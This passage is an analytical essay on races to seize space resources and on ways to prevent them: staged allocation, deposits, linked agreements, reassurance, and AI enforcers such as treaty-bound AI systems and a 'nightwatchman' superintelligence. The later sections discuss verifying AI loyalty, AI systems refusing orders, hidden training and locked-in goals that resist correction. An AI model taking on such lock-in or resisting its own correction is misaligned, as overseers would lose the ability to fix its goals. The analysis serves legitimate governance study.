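The doubling model suits the solar system, where an early start lets a power build more machines. Beyond it, the outcome depends on who arrives first. If two powers launch probes from the solar system at the same speed, the one that launches a day earlier reaches every destination a day earlier. The swarm of collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could, within hours, launch probes toward every reachable galaxy. A power with such a swarm might therefore take almost everything, even if its rivals responded within a week.

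Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode lists several advantages for whoever industrialises the solar system first. Good orbits are scarce, an early starter gets more chances to improve its designs, and material mined in space doesn't have to be launched from Earth. But it also discusses how rivals might fight back, by jamming or hacking satellites, aiming lasers at them from the ground, or striking launch sites. These responses use force, and defence dominance doesn't rule them out while everyone still lives on one planet.

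The other powers might also overtake the first mover's probes. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated when a later, faster probe arrives first. Over a billion light years, a speed advantage of about a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. The table applies his formula to a first probe that travels at half the speed of light.

| Distance to the target | How much faster a probe launched a year later must travel |
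|---|---|
| 4 light years | 14% |
| 100 light years | 0.5% |
| 2.5 million light years | 0.00002% |
| 1 billion light years | 0.00000005% |

A year's head start is valuable for the nearest stars but almost worthless for distant galaxies, which hold most of the resources, so there is good reason not to rush. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stopped improving. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, reaches a similar result by a different argument. In two cases he could solve, colonists who care only about staying at the front of the expansion do best to stay at home until growth there slows.

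But dust and radiation destroy probes that travel too fast, so there is a limit to how fast they can go. Once both sides can reach that limit, later probes can't overtake earlier ones, and an early launch is decisive again.

Sandberg also doubts that rivals would divide space in proportion to their capacity. If two groups start together and can see each other's actions, the richer one can send a slightly faster probe to every target and win them all. If the poorer group concentrated on a few targets, the richer group could send faster probes to those too. If so, a power with 51% of the capacity might take nearly everything in an open race. A threat to match any seizure would then frighten the weaker powers but encourage the strongest one. The weaker powers' best hope would be surprise, and Sandberg notes that they may want to launch early and in secret.

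The group that starts out richer doesn't always win, though. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to get there directly, but can arrive after 214 years by first collecting resources from nearby stars. The richer group could have done the same, so the rival gets there first only because the richer group makes a mistake.

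The others could also start on a larger scale than the first mover did. A secret programme has to begin with little equipment, but the others could act openly and use everything they have. Each doubling of their starting equipment cancels one doubling of the first mover's head start. They could easily make up a lead of two or three doublings this way, but to make up 12 they would need about 4,000 times as much equipment as the first mover began with.

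A first mover could therefore plausibly take nearly everything if its industry doubled within weeks, or if it reached the speed limit and launched everywhere at once. It would struggle to do so if growth took years and its rivals watched closely.

### What a race would destroy

Carrying out the threat to match a seizure would end the long reflection for everyone, so the threat is hard to believe when the seizure is small. Suppose one of two equal powers seizes 4% of the resources and then stops. If the second goes back to waiting, the two can still divide the remaining 96% equally, and the second gets 48%. If it instead starts a race that wastes a fifth of what is left, it gets about 38%. The second power will probably not retaliate, and the first can try again later.

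A limited response would be more credible. The second power could take 4% and then stop too, which would remove the first mover's gain and leave 92% for the reflection. With ten equal powers, though, matching a 4% seizure would use up 40% of the resources. Each side would also have to believe that the other had stopped.

The amount a full race would waste is disputed. Hanson models colonists with differing values who hop from star to star. The first to arrive at a system keeps what it finds, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system in advance. After enough hops, the fastest travelers make up the front of the expansion. If each colony there founded two new ones on average, its members could leave a little sooner with fewer resources, or fly faster and lose more probes, and still keep up their numbers while pulling ahead. Colonies keep making these trades until each founds only one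 successor on average, however many probes it launches. Everything that could have supported a lasting society then goes into speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Sandberg expects far less waste. A power that launches directly at distant galaxies makes few hops, so there is little time for selection. The probes also take little energy compared with the resources they reach. By his figures, launching at speeds far beyond what dust is likely to allow would take at most about 100 million solar systems' worth of resources, and at least 10²¹ stars are within range. The main exception is a race in which rivals have all reached the speed limit and might send huge numbers of extra probes to improve their chances.

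Sandberg's argument seems stronger for the first wave of probes, which a few powers would launch with a clear view of the downsides. Hanson's may apply better to the probes' descendants. Hanson (2008) argues that whether they plunder their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg agrees that coordination becomes impossible over large distances, and warns that bad ground rules at the start could still lead to enormous losses. Forethought considers it very unclear how much would be wasted, partly because nobody knows whether a civilisation could quickly turn most of a star's energy into faster probes.

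A race might therefore waste very little, which would be good news for the future but would make the threat of one less frightening.

The threat can also cause the race it is meant to prevent. A power that expects everyone to seize resources after the first violation has a strong reason not to be second. Suppose two equal powers would each lose 60% of their output if cooperation ended, whoever ended it, and would split the resources equally if they seized them at the same moment. With the monthly doubling time and a year's delay, a power should seize if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to do so is more than roughly one in three. With the 20-year doubling time, it should wait unless it is about 99% sure that its rival is about to seize.

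## Ways to make restraint pay or to prevent seizure

Powers in that position will hold back only if something changes what they could gain, what they could lose or what they expect of each other. Under the share condition, exclusion deters a very patient power only if f(1 − L) ≤ s. The powers could therefore try to shrink f, raise s, or make a violator lose something besides cooperation. They could also try to make seizure impossible, which would make deterrence unnecessary.

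### Opening space in stages

In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a proposal to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to the essay *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a supplement on space floats the idea of distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

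Stages like these could reduce the gain from a single breach. Suppose two equal powers open space in n equal stages and agree to split each one evenly. Either could break the agreement and take 90% of a stage before the other responded, after which they would split the remaining stages evenly. A violator that did this in k stages would end up with 50% + 40% × k/n of the total.

| Stages in all | Stages captured before a response | Violator's final share, f | Smallest L that deters |
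|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 54% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 50.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 70% | 29% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 44% |

With a hundred stages and a prompt response, even the 1.4% of income that the United States might lose by ending all trade would be a sufficient penalty. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years first, then leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later contest or civic process. At a distance of 300 million light years, a new shell would add only about a hundred-thousandth to what the powers had already divided, so cheating on one shell would gain very little. But stages stop helping if a violator can capture many of them at once, and because the boundaries between shells do not slow a probe, a launcher that can reach one shell can probably reach the next thousand.

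Stages based on equipment would be harder to skip. The powers could first allow asteroid mines, then large solar collectors, and only much later launchers that can reach other stars. A violator would have to build for years before it could seize anything outside the solar system, and the other powers could watch the construction.

In a comment on Forethought's essay about AI enforcers, a reader proposes something similar. Before anyone left the solar system, everybody would get ten times more resources, see what went wrong, and then get ten times more again. This seems a good way to learn, but tenfold steps would do little to deter seizure if the powers used them for all of space. The last step would contain 90% of all resources, and a violator that took 90% of that step would end up with 86% of the total.

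Early stages carry another risk, because resources produce more resources. A power that took 90% of the first stage might have nine times its rival's industry when the second stage opened, and could then take most of the second stage too.

The model in Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) suggests a way to limit this. In each period, two states decide whether to build another unit of arms and whether to attack. Suppose an attacker wins if it has at least 1.5 times as many arms as its opponent. If both have two units and one builds a third without a response, it has three against two and could win. If both have three, one more unit gives only four against three, which is not enough, so both states build three units and then stop. By the same arithmetic, if a state could secretly add five units at once, both would need eleven.

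A hidden addition of a fixed size matters less when every power already has a lot of industry. Powers that developed the solar system together, at the same pace, would have less to fear from one secret factory than powers that had built almost nothing. This protection disappears if the hidden machines can copy themselves, because a secret doubling adds more machines when there are already many. Once the solar system was developed, every power would also have the industry to build a launcher.

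### Deposits

If a breach could still capture a large share, the powers could each put up something valuable that a violator would forfeit. Let K be the value of the deposit, as a fraction of all the resources at stake. A very patient power keeps the agreement if f(1 − L) − K ≤ s, so the deposit has to be at least

**K = f(1 − L) − s.**

Suppose a power could seize 90% of the resources, would lose 10% of its output through exclusion, and expects 50% of the resources from waiting. Seizing is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% of the resources, so the deposit has to be worth 31% of them to offset the advantage of seizing. That is more than three fifths of what the power expects from waiting.

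Nobody could put up that much in advance, because on the earlier scale, where a power's present resources are 1 unit and the prize is a billion, the deposit would have to be 310 million units. Combining deposits with stages makes the sums manageable. With a hundred stages, cheating on one gains at most 0.4% of the total, while each power receives 0.5% of the total from every stage that goes as planned. The powers could leave most of their shares from the first stage as deposits to guarantee the second, but the first stage would need some other guarantee.

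*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses deposits for a different purpose, which is to assure rivals of the United States that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Placing assets with a third party is one of the paper's more speculative ideas, and the paper identifies several problems with it. The United States could behave well until it got the deposit back and then attack. A sum that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made rich. A country strong enough to dominate the others might also be able to take its deposit back by force.

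The return date is less of a problem for a long reflection, because the powers could return all deposits once they had finished dividing space and nothing was left to seize. Defence dominance would also help the holder of a deposit protect it from theft, but a holder that can keep a deposit safe from its owner can also refuse to give it back.

Patell and Guest suggest computer chips as an asset that a country could leave on deposit indefinitely. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Powers in space could similarly run part of their industry in each other's territory.

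But if the powers hold each other's deposits, a violator loses its own and keeps everyone else's. If the deposits are equal, the gain offsets the loss and the scheme deters nothing. A deposit therefore has to be worth much more to its owner than to its holder. Medieval rulers achieved this by exchanging relatives as hostages. Chips that run only with the owner's key might also work, since the holder could destroy them but not use them. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which advanced AI would not make more abundant. A power with bounded values might conceivably care more about its artefacts than about extra galaxies, but a power with linear values would not.

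### Linking agreements

Instead of adding deposits, the powers could make one agreement support another. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies this idea for firms that compete in several markets. These firms can threaten to end their collusion in every market if anyone cheats in one. The threat helps only if, in some market, the penalty for cheating is larger than needed to deter it. If all the markets are alike, a firm that cheats will cheat in all of them at once, so the gain and the penalty grow in the same proportion and linking the markets changes nothing.

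Suppose a power would gain 60 by breaking the space agreement and lose future cooperation worth 30, so the agreement fails alone. Breaking a separate trade agreement would gain it 10 and lose it 50. If the other powers link the agreements, breaking both would gain it 70 and lose it 80, so it keeps both. But if the trade agreement were worth only 35 to the power, it would lose only 65 by breaking both and still gain 70. Both agreements would then fail, even though the trade agreement would have survived alone.

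The powers would probably gain less from linking than firms do. Exclusion already ends every kind of cooperation with the violator, so the exclusion loss, L, already includes the value of the trade agreement. To increase L, the powers would have to find new ways to cooperate that a violator would not want to lose.

### A better share for waiting

A power that is hard to punish might still wait if it expected a good enough share. Each power needs a share of at least f(1 − L), using its own value of f. The shares in an agreed division add up to 1. If F is the total of what all the powers could seize, each supposing that it moved first, then some division deters everyone only if F(1 − L) ≤ 1, or

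**L ≥ 1 − 1/F.**

F is usually more than 1, since the powers cannot all move first. Suppose there are ten powers, of which one could seize 60% and the others 10% each, so F is 1.5. Under an equal division, the strongest power would get 10%, and exclusion would have to reduce its output by 83% to deter it. If it got 40% and the other nine shared the rest equally, a 33% loss would be enough to deter all ten. No division could deter them all with a smaller loss.

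But this rewards the power that poses the greatest threat. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue*, the *AI 2040* supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risks. Each power would then try to increase its own f, and F would rise.

Trade could let the power most tempted to seize space resources get more of them without anyone conceding them in advance. In the ending of *AI 2040*, people can sell their claims on space, so those who most want galaxies can buy them from people who would rather have something on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* objects that this would turn the distribution of wealth at the time advanced AI arrived into permanent ownership of the universe. It compares this to the privatisation of Soviet industry, when ordinary Russians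 sold their shares cheaply and a few people gained control of the companies. It proposes banning such sales, at least for the resources that determine how long people can live. A ban might well be fairer, but it would leave a power with linear values no peaceful way to get more than its allotted share.

The powers could also make the division more certain, which would lower the exclusion loss needed to deter them. But they would have to settle the shares early, and the settlement might not last. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the example of a hypothetical treaty in 1700 in which England hands over parts of Canada to the other major powers in return for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, since its signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up.

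The powers could limit this problem by guaranteeing only as much as deterrence requires. If L is 25% and each of two equal powers could seize 60%, guaranteeing each of them 45% is enough. The reflection could then decide what to do with the other 10%, and how each power should use its own share.

### Restoring the threat of force

Exclusion is the harshest penalty only because defence dominance rules out conquest. If the powers kept some way to strike each other, they could threaten a violator with much worse.

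Arming to prevent seizure would cost money even if nobody ever attacked. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter attacks, take territory and get its way in other disputes. Both states could save money by limiting their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Buying arms for deterrence makes the status quo less valuable, which makes peace harder to protect.

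Suppose peace without arms is worth 10 a year to each side and war is worth 7 on average, so peace is better by 3. If each side has to spend 2 a year on arms, peace is better by only 1. Each may respond to the greater danger of war by arming more, which makes peace worth still less. In Fearon's 2011 model, states sometimes fight at the outset because they expect the arms build-up needed for a stable peace to cost too much.

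A threat of mutual destruction might be cheaper, since it could require fewer weapons, but it is hard to believe that a power would carry it out over distant galaxies. Suppose a rival has launched probes that will eventually give it 90% of the reachable universe. The victim can still have the remaining 10%, or about two billion galaxies, unless it starts a war that destroys both sides. Such a war would not stop the probes, and the victim's citizens would die over a loss they might not otherwise have noticed for millions of years.

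The powers could make the response automatic, but a single false alarm would then destroy them.

A threat to strike the launcher is more believable, because it would stop the seizure instead of avenging it. Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors would take decades to build and would stay in orbit around the Sun, so rivals who noticed them in time could damage them without destroying themselves. This would work only if every power left its collectors poorly defended, and each would be tempted to protect them. Weapons that can damage a launcher's collectors could also cut off an innocent neighbour's energy, so the powers would still face the ordinary security dilemma.

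### Reassurance

Some powers might seize resources only because they fear a rival is about to. Reassurance could remove that fear, but it would not stop a leader from wanting a larger share.

Between equals, reassurance could still be decisive, because each may be content to wait if it trusts the other to do the same.

*Demonstrating Restraint* uses a model to show how hard it is for a power to convince a rival that it will be restrained. In the model, the United States is about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, and a rival must decide whether to start a war before that happens. The rival does not know whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. If the United States makes a sacrifice that it cannot recover whatever it does later, the rival learns nothing, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice to avoid the war and then attack once it was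 strong enough. A promise with a penalty for breaking it can work, but only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. Likewise, a power that wants to reassure its neighbours that it will not seize space resources needs a penalty at least as large as its gain from seizing them, which may be enormous.

Patell and Guest also point out that governments change. A sincere leader cannot bind a successor, and the same leader may become more aggressive as domination becomes feasible. A promise to wait 10,000 years would have to survive hundreds of changes of government.

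They are more hopeful about realistic situations, where the rival doubts that an overwhelming advantage is possible or expects to catch up eventually. Reassurance then only needs to make war look a little less attractive. They suggest combining modest measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave.

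Patell and Guest also consider weapons that physically cannot attack first. Such a weapon has to determine whether its own side is under attack, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A weapon that locks itself when it leaves a certain area has a simpler task, because it only has to detect its own location.

The powers could build all their space machinery to shut down beyond a set boundary, such as the orbit of Neptune, which would suit a long reflection well. They would have to verify that the machines worked this way. They would also have to check that nobody was secretly building unrestricted machines, which is much harder.

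### A punisher with no interests of its own

Boycotts and wars also hurt the powers that carry them out, so a violator may expect those powers to back down. A machine with a fixed program would not back down. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) studies communication networks in which selfish users create congestion or interference for each other. The paper adds an "intervention device" that watches the users and can interfere with them. The device has no payoff of its own, follows a rule that its designer chose, and can only make users worse off.

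The device can join in punishing a violator, which holds the violator to a lower minmax payoff than the other users could impose alone. Xiao and colleagues proved a folk theorem using this lower payoff. They found that a device can make more outcomes sustainable and reduce the patience users need, and they worked out how powerful it has to be for a given discount factor.

The same idea would help against a permanent gain. If a device could take i a year from a violator, the earlier condition would become

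**g ≤ δ(c − p + i).**

In the earlier example, the seizer was still 3 a year ahead after being excluded, so a device that destroyed slightly more than 3 a year would deter a sufficiently patient seizer. The seizer could not bribe the device or renegotiate with it.

But defence dominance would keep out a device just as it keeps out an army, so the device would have to be inside the power's territory before the violation, with the power's consent. The model also assumes that the device observes everything the players do. A machine that was already inside and could detect a launcher under construction would be more useful for stopping the launch than for punishing it afterwards.

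### Treaties that AI systems enforce

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how two countries could use AI to enforce a treaty. They would train an AI system that understood the treaty and had the goal of enforcing it. Every military and law-enforcement AI and robot in both countries would obey the treaty and prevent anyone from building machines that didn't. The countries would store copies of the original system in several places and reload it from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading it to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

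If a government under such a treaty ordered its machines to seize a star system, the machines would refuse. The government would gain nothing by trying, so its neighbours would not need to threaten it.

Each country would have to verify that the other's AI systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Patell and Guest explain that such guarantees are far off. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests, and a country could pass every inspection while training another system in a secret data centre.

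An AI system that kept the treaty might help design a successor that did not. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that this could make it impossible to correct a mistake in the AI system's goals, and that the same technology could lock in malicious rules as easily as good ones.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a single AI enforcer for the whole world. The United States and China, for example, would agree on its duties and then train it openly enough for each to check it for hidden loyalties. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and premature claims to space. If Singapore claimed part of the galaxy and sent probes to colonise it, the watchman would stop the probes. The watchman would be by far the most capable AI in the world, so the proposal relies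 on a dominant authority with a narrow job rather than on powers restraining each other as equals.

If neither China nor the United States trusted a joint system, each could build its own. The Chinese system might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American one oversaw everyone else. The essay leaves open how they would settle a disagreement.

A reply to the essay points out that negotiations depend on what happens if they fail. Today, the last resort is war. With a watchman in place, countries that failed to agree about something on Earth could fall back on existing property rights, but nobody owns the stars. The powers might therefore have to settle the difficult question of how to divide them before building the watchman, and any power that expected to do better without it could refuse.

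The share condition therefore also applies to prevention, but at an earlier stage. A leader that could seize 60% of space and lose little by doing so has no selfish reason to help build a machine that will limit it to 25%. Agreement would be much easier before anyone knew who the leader would be.

### An enforcer on every probe

Even if the powers finish their reflection and divide space peacefully, their colonies could start seizing resources from each other. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. News from other star systems would take far longer, so a government on Earth could not control colonies there.

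The essay develops an idea the *AI 2040* supplement mentions in passing. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony the probe founded. Any probe leaving that colony would have to carry a copy, so the system would spread with settlement.

The nightwatchman would let colonists govern themselves as they wished, but it would stop them from taking other people's territory, wasting resources in a race to expand, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop attempts to destroy everyone else. One possible method is to trigger vacuum decay, which would create a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle inside it. Punishment afterwards would be useless against such an attack. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance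 that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

To do its job, the nightwatchman would have to monitor:

- the growth of industry, possibly including every large industrial facility in the star system
- the creation of other superintelligent systems, which would have to share its goals or be unable to interfere with it
- the use of computers and other resources, in case they served a forbidden purpose
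- the construction and launch of spacecraft, and any attempt to disable the nightwatchman itself

The nightwatchman removes the need for later punishment because it is already in the star system when someone starts to build a launcher. The others don't have to notice the violation, agree on a response or keep up a boycott. A nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between star systems. Earl and Andy, the traders in different galaxies, could each have a local nightwatchman check that they kept their side of the bargain.

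Forethought asks for "100% reliability" from the nightwatchman, meaning that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. At least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so if each had a nightwatchman, each one's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²¹.

Backups could achieve this against random faults. If a nightwatchman ran on five computers but needed only one, and each had an independent one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be one in 10²⁵. But backups don't help against a design error that all five share. Forethought hopes that formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, might remove such errors, but the proof can't show that the specification itself is wise.

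A more basic difficulty is that the nightwatchman has to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space. Forethought warns that colonists who left without one might outrun or overpower any nightwatchman sent after them. A power that broke a long reflection would be the least likely to put one on its probes. The proposal could therefore keep the peace among colonies after an orderly settlement, but it could not stop the first illegal launch from the solar system, because that would require an enforcer at home.

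Forethought accepts that the first nightwatchmen could lock in a bad set of rules. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change might prevent moral progress, and colonists would find a way around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought therefore wants careful reflection before the final version. It also thinks the plan may lock in little more than is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

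If the nightwatchmen all had the same design, they would also share its flaws. A 1% chance of a fatal flaw in that design would mean a 1% chance of losing control everywhere at once. Ten independent designs, each with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, would almost never all fail, but the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 10%. If vacuum decay is possible, a single uncontrolled star system might destroy the others.

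The surveillance would have to be extensive, which some people would find objectionable in itself. Forethought suggests matching it to the danger, with strict monitoring for vacuum decay and looser monitoring for unpaid taxes. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but then nobody could prevent suffering within a galaxy. Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, and would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow set of rules.

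During a long reflection, an enforcer's job could be much simpler because it would need only one rule, that nothing capable of settling another star system may leave this one. The powers could also make the enforcer temporary. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and those took effect after another four years. Other countries were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

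An expiry date would be more dangerous for a ban on launches. If the ban lapsed on a known day, every power would prepare to launch that day, and the strongest would have a reason to block renewal. If the ban continued until everyone agreed to end it, any power that preferred to leave space empty could keep it in force forever. The powers could avoid both problems by choosing a division of space resources that would take effect if they failed to renew the ban, but they would have to agree on that division before the reflection began.
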